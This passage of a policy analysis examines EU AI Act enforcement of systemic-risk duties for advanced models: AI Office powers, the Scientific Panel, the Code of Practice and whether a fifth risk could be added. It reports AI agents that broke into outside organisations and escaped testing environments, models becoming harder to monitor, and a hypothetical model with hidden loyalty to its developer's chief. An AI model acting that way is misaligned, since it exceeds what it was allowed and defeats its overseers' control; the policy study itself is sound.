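A signatory that counted characteristics would rank emotional dependence last, although it may affect the most people. It scores low largely because it develops slowly and in private, which also makes it harder for anyone outside the company to notice. By contrast, the harm from the Grok images was fast, public and hard to reverse, but none of that makes it specific to the most capable models. Only the attack by agents clearly depended on advanced capabilities, and it fell under two risks that every signatory already had to assess.

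## What supervisors have done so far

The AI Office's first major case arose from the attack on Hugging Face. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack, and soon sent formal questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations. Its powers extend beyond the four specified risks. It could raise a risk that a provider had never considered, or challenge a provider's decision to reject one. So far, though, its known enforcement work on safety has mostly concerned hacking and loss of control.

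### How public bodies can raise a new risk

The mildest method is to publish information. If the AI Office issued a short paper on emotional dependence, all signatories would have to consider it, though they could still reject the risk at step (c).

The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the Scientific Panel in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but doesn't have to.

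The scientific panel is the nearest thing the AI Act has to the foresight unit that the Code's chairs asked for. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, expected it to monitor risks that are not yet apparent, and the European Commission lists "emergent systemic risks" among the panel members' fields. Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code, are members. But most of the experts have university jobs, so they can hardly look for new risks full time. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, also objected to quotas that guaranteed every member state a seat, and wanted more people with experience in foresight and in testing advanced models.

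Article 90 suits risks that come from a single model better than risks that several models create together. If the panel suspected that a model had a hidden loyalty to its developer's chief executive, it could name the model and describe the danger. In the invented case of the ten desks, each of the five models adds little to the risk by itself, so if the panel sent an alert about each one, every alert would look weak.

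Article 91 is more useful for harms of that kind. It lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office could use it to collect all five providers' market shares. It could also ask any provider for its list of candidate risks and its reasons for rejecting some of them, which the Model Report may leave out.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how. The Commission can demand at least as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what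 the evaluators are doing. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel as evaluators without a call for applications.

Such access would help an investigator look for a hidden loyalty or find out how far a developer's internal model is ahead of the models on sale. It would help much less with mass job loss, because the evidence is in other companies' payroll records.

### Corrective measures and fines

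Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation if an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that rejected the risk at step (c) could not rely solely on its own conclusion, but it could argue in court that the Commission misread Article 3(65).

A provider with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The same maximum applies to a company that gives the Commission misleading information or refuses access to a model.

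The procedure works best for sudden dangers. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law. For slow harms, a time limit may prevent a fine. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose one, although an investigation interrupts that period, and if the conduct is continuing, the period starts only when it ends. If a company searched for risks carelessly in 2026 and the harm took ten years to appear, it might argue that the Commission was too late to fine it.

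The European Commission intends to focus its enforcement for companies that sign the Code on whether they adhere to it. That makes it easier to act against a company that never listed candidate risks than against one whose list missed an important risk.

### What adding a fifth specified risk would take

A fifth specified risk would spare the AI Office from arguing with each signatory separately. There are several ways to get something close to it:

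| Route | Who decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Amending Appendix 1.4 of the Code | The drafters of a revised text, and then each company that chooses to accept it | Companies that accept the text must assess the risk |
| Commission guidelines on the definition of systemic risk | The Commission | Not binding on providers, but they show how the Commission will enforce the Act |
| A harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but a provider that follows it is presumed to comply |
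| Amending the AI Act | The Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Every provider in the upper tier must assess the risk |

Amending the Code looks like the easiest option. Article 56 tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating the review of codes, particularly as standards emerge. Since the Digital Omnibus, the Commission would only have to publish an assessment of the new version. But the Act does not specify who should write a revised code or how many signatories must agree to it. Companies signed the July 2025 text, so any that objected to a fifth named risk could presumably refuse the new version and show compliance another way.

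The new risk would also have to meet the definition in Article 3(65). The dispute over "specific to" would return, though the drafters could settle it once for all signatories. The Commission cannot avoid this dispute by changing the definition. It can use a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to amend the compute thresholds but not Article 3(65).

Commitment 4 would create a further difficulty, because signatories must define capability tiers for every specified risk. OpenAI has published none for harmful manipulation, and would probably find them even harder to define for emotional dependence. The drafters might have to relax this requirement before adding a risk of this kind.

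There is no sign that anyone has begun this work. The third draft recommended a review every two years, which would put the first in July 2027 if the AI Office followed that recommendation. No timetable for a review appears to be public, nor does any proposal for a fifth risk.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, companies in the upper tier received additional questions about Article 55. Those questions may have covered the search for further risks, but no published account mentions it.

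In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about twenty had received questions about copyright, TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported. Chinese companies were among the recipients. The power to ask these questions comes from the Act, so a company can receive them even if it declines to sign the Code.

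In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She did not mention risk identification. Of the three subjects, monitoring is the most relevant to risks beyond the four named ones, because it can reveal a harm that nobody thought to test for.

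OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both then handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report. By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a spokesperson's account of the questions, which concerned the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment in response. A company could answer that question by describing either a new risk on its list or improvements to its tests for loss of control.

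The cases have raised a legal problem that could affect the search for further risks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes uncertainty over whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion covers the tests. The Commission has two good replies. Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An attack on another company's servers looks more like real-world conditions than laboratory ones, although neither developer meant to test its models there.

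If the lawyers are right, a developer that kept its best model for its own use for a year might claim the same exclusion. The AI Office would then struggle to examine exclusive access, one of the main ways power could become concentrated, until the model went on sale.

### What the advisory bodies have discussed

The Signatory Taskforce, where signatories meet the AI Office, has come closer to addressing how companies identify risks. At its third meeting, the Taskforce discussed how companies should forecast risks and identify scenarios for harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. At the fourth, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways for companies to use data on model usage in their post-market monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses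 AI safety and copyright obligations*.

Digital Magazin, a German publication, reports that the office wants these data to inform several stages of the assessment. This would be valuable if risk identification were one of them, because a company whose records showed that thousands of people talked to its chatbot all night could not then leave the finding to its product team alone.

Participants at the July meeting also discussed "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company accept more risk because its competitors have already released comparably unsafe models. According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office would accept this reasoning only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. In the ten-desk case, each provider could argue that its customers would otherwise buy from the other four. The AI Office evidently distrusts this argument when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable,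 but it does not seem to have addressed its use at step (c), where a company could use it to avoid identifying the risk at all.

The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. All three fall within or close to a specified risk. The Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no qualified alert, though the panel could have sent one without any announcement.

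The Advisory Forum, which represents companies, academics and civil society, has given the clearest sign of official interest in a risk outside the four named ones. At its meeting on 16 November, small groups discussed AI companions or AI agents as possible subjects for its future advice, according to Uuk, but neither was settled yet. The forum cannot send a qualified alert, but the AI Office could publish the forum's findings for signatories to consider.

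The forum's members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of two co-chairs. In 2025 she had warned that the Code would make assessing serious rights risks optional, so she has an interest in how companies search for them. Non-profits like hers are a minority on the forum, however. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* counts 36 registered non-profit organisations among 174 members and argues that this is not the balanced representation the Act requires.

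### Guidance that could help with further risks

The European Commission has begun to publish detailed interpretations of the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from 28 October, analyses Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for systemic risks. It examines the wording, context and purpose of each measure and ends with practical recommendations, including a checklist. The Commission does not appear to have published a similar report on Commitment 2, the part of the Code that matters most here. Such a report could explain what "specific to" means and what records a company should keep of the candidate risks it rejects.

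Even the report on Commitment 8 is somewhat relevant to the search for new risks. Under Measure 8.1, companies must allocate responsibility for owning, overseeing, monitoring and checking systemic risks. A company can easily put its security chief in charge of cyber offence, but unless it also makes somebody responsible for finding new risks, each manager may assume that the job is someone else's.

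The AI Office has done more on evaluators. In July it met specialists from 19 organisations to discuss a proposed system for scoring external evaluators' expertise and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office chose the specialists partly for their experience in evaluating such models. This makes sense for cyber offence, but a psychiatrist who studies chatbot dependence might have no such experience. If the final criteria for evaluators gave that experience too much weight, a signatory could more easily claim that nobody was qualified to examine a new risk.

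The office's next workshop, in January 2027, looks more promising for some of the harms that ordinary tests miss. It will cover "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* gives training data, internal deployment logs and incident records as examples of what they might see. An auditor would need roughly these records to investigate a hidden loyalty or a developer's exclusive use of its best model. The call also raises the question of which systemic risks suit this method. Power concentration would be a good risk to discuss there, though the call does not name it.

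### Whether the AI Office can check what it is told

In November 2026 three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the heads of state or government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow up its requests with all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as those about computing use and evaluation results.

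The European Council does not appear to have replied publicly, but some governments share the concern. Finland and Estonia wrote that Europe needs an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Hungary has proposed putting external evaluators inside the laboratories that develop these models.

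The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If the safety unit worked only on the ten or so companies that received safety questions, it would have about four people for each. The office has also contracted outside researchers such as METR for oversight and evaluation, according to Digi24's *Avertismentele privind riscul ca inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report based on Politico. It is unclear whether any of their work concerns risks beyond the four named ones.

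Expertise may be a bigger constraint than staff numbers. Virkkunen said most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They are well placed to question a company about an escaped agent, but less so about how a chatbot affects teenagers or how automation affects a civil service. To question companies about those effects, the office would need to hire or contract economists, psychologists and political scientists.

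The office can also hear from people who know what a company left out. Mätzler reports that it has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. The platform lawsuits suggest that the whistleblower tool could matter most. If a company's researchers measured emotional dependence and its managers kept the results out of the Model Report, an employee could tell the office without waiting for a court to order disclosure.

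The letter's criticism is fair for the four specified risks, where the AI Office needs to know whether a company's test results are true. For further risks, verification is not enough, because a company that rejects a candidate risk may make no claim for an inspector to verify. The office would first have to ask what the company considered, which would take little effort. It could use Article 91 to request from all ten companies the list from step (a) and the reasons for each rejection, and then compare the answers.

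No public account shows that the AI Office has compared the ten companies' lists of risks. Four months is a short time, and it would have been odd for a new supervisor to start with the concentration of power while AI agents were breaking into companies. But the incidents also show how easily urgent cases can take up a small office's time. Comparing lists also would not uncover a risk that all ten companies had missed. The office would have to rely on the Scientific Panel, the Advisory Forum or its own staff to notice such a risk.
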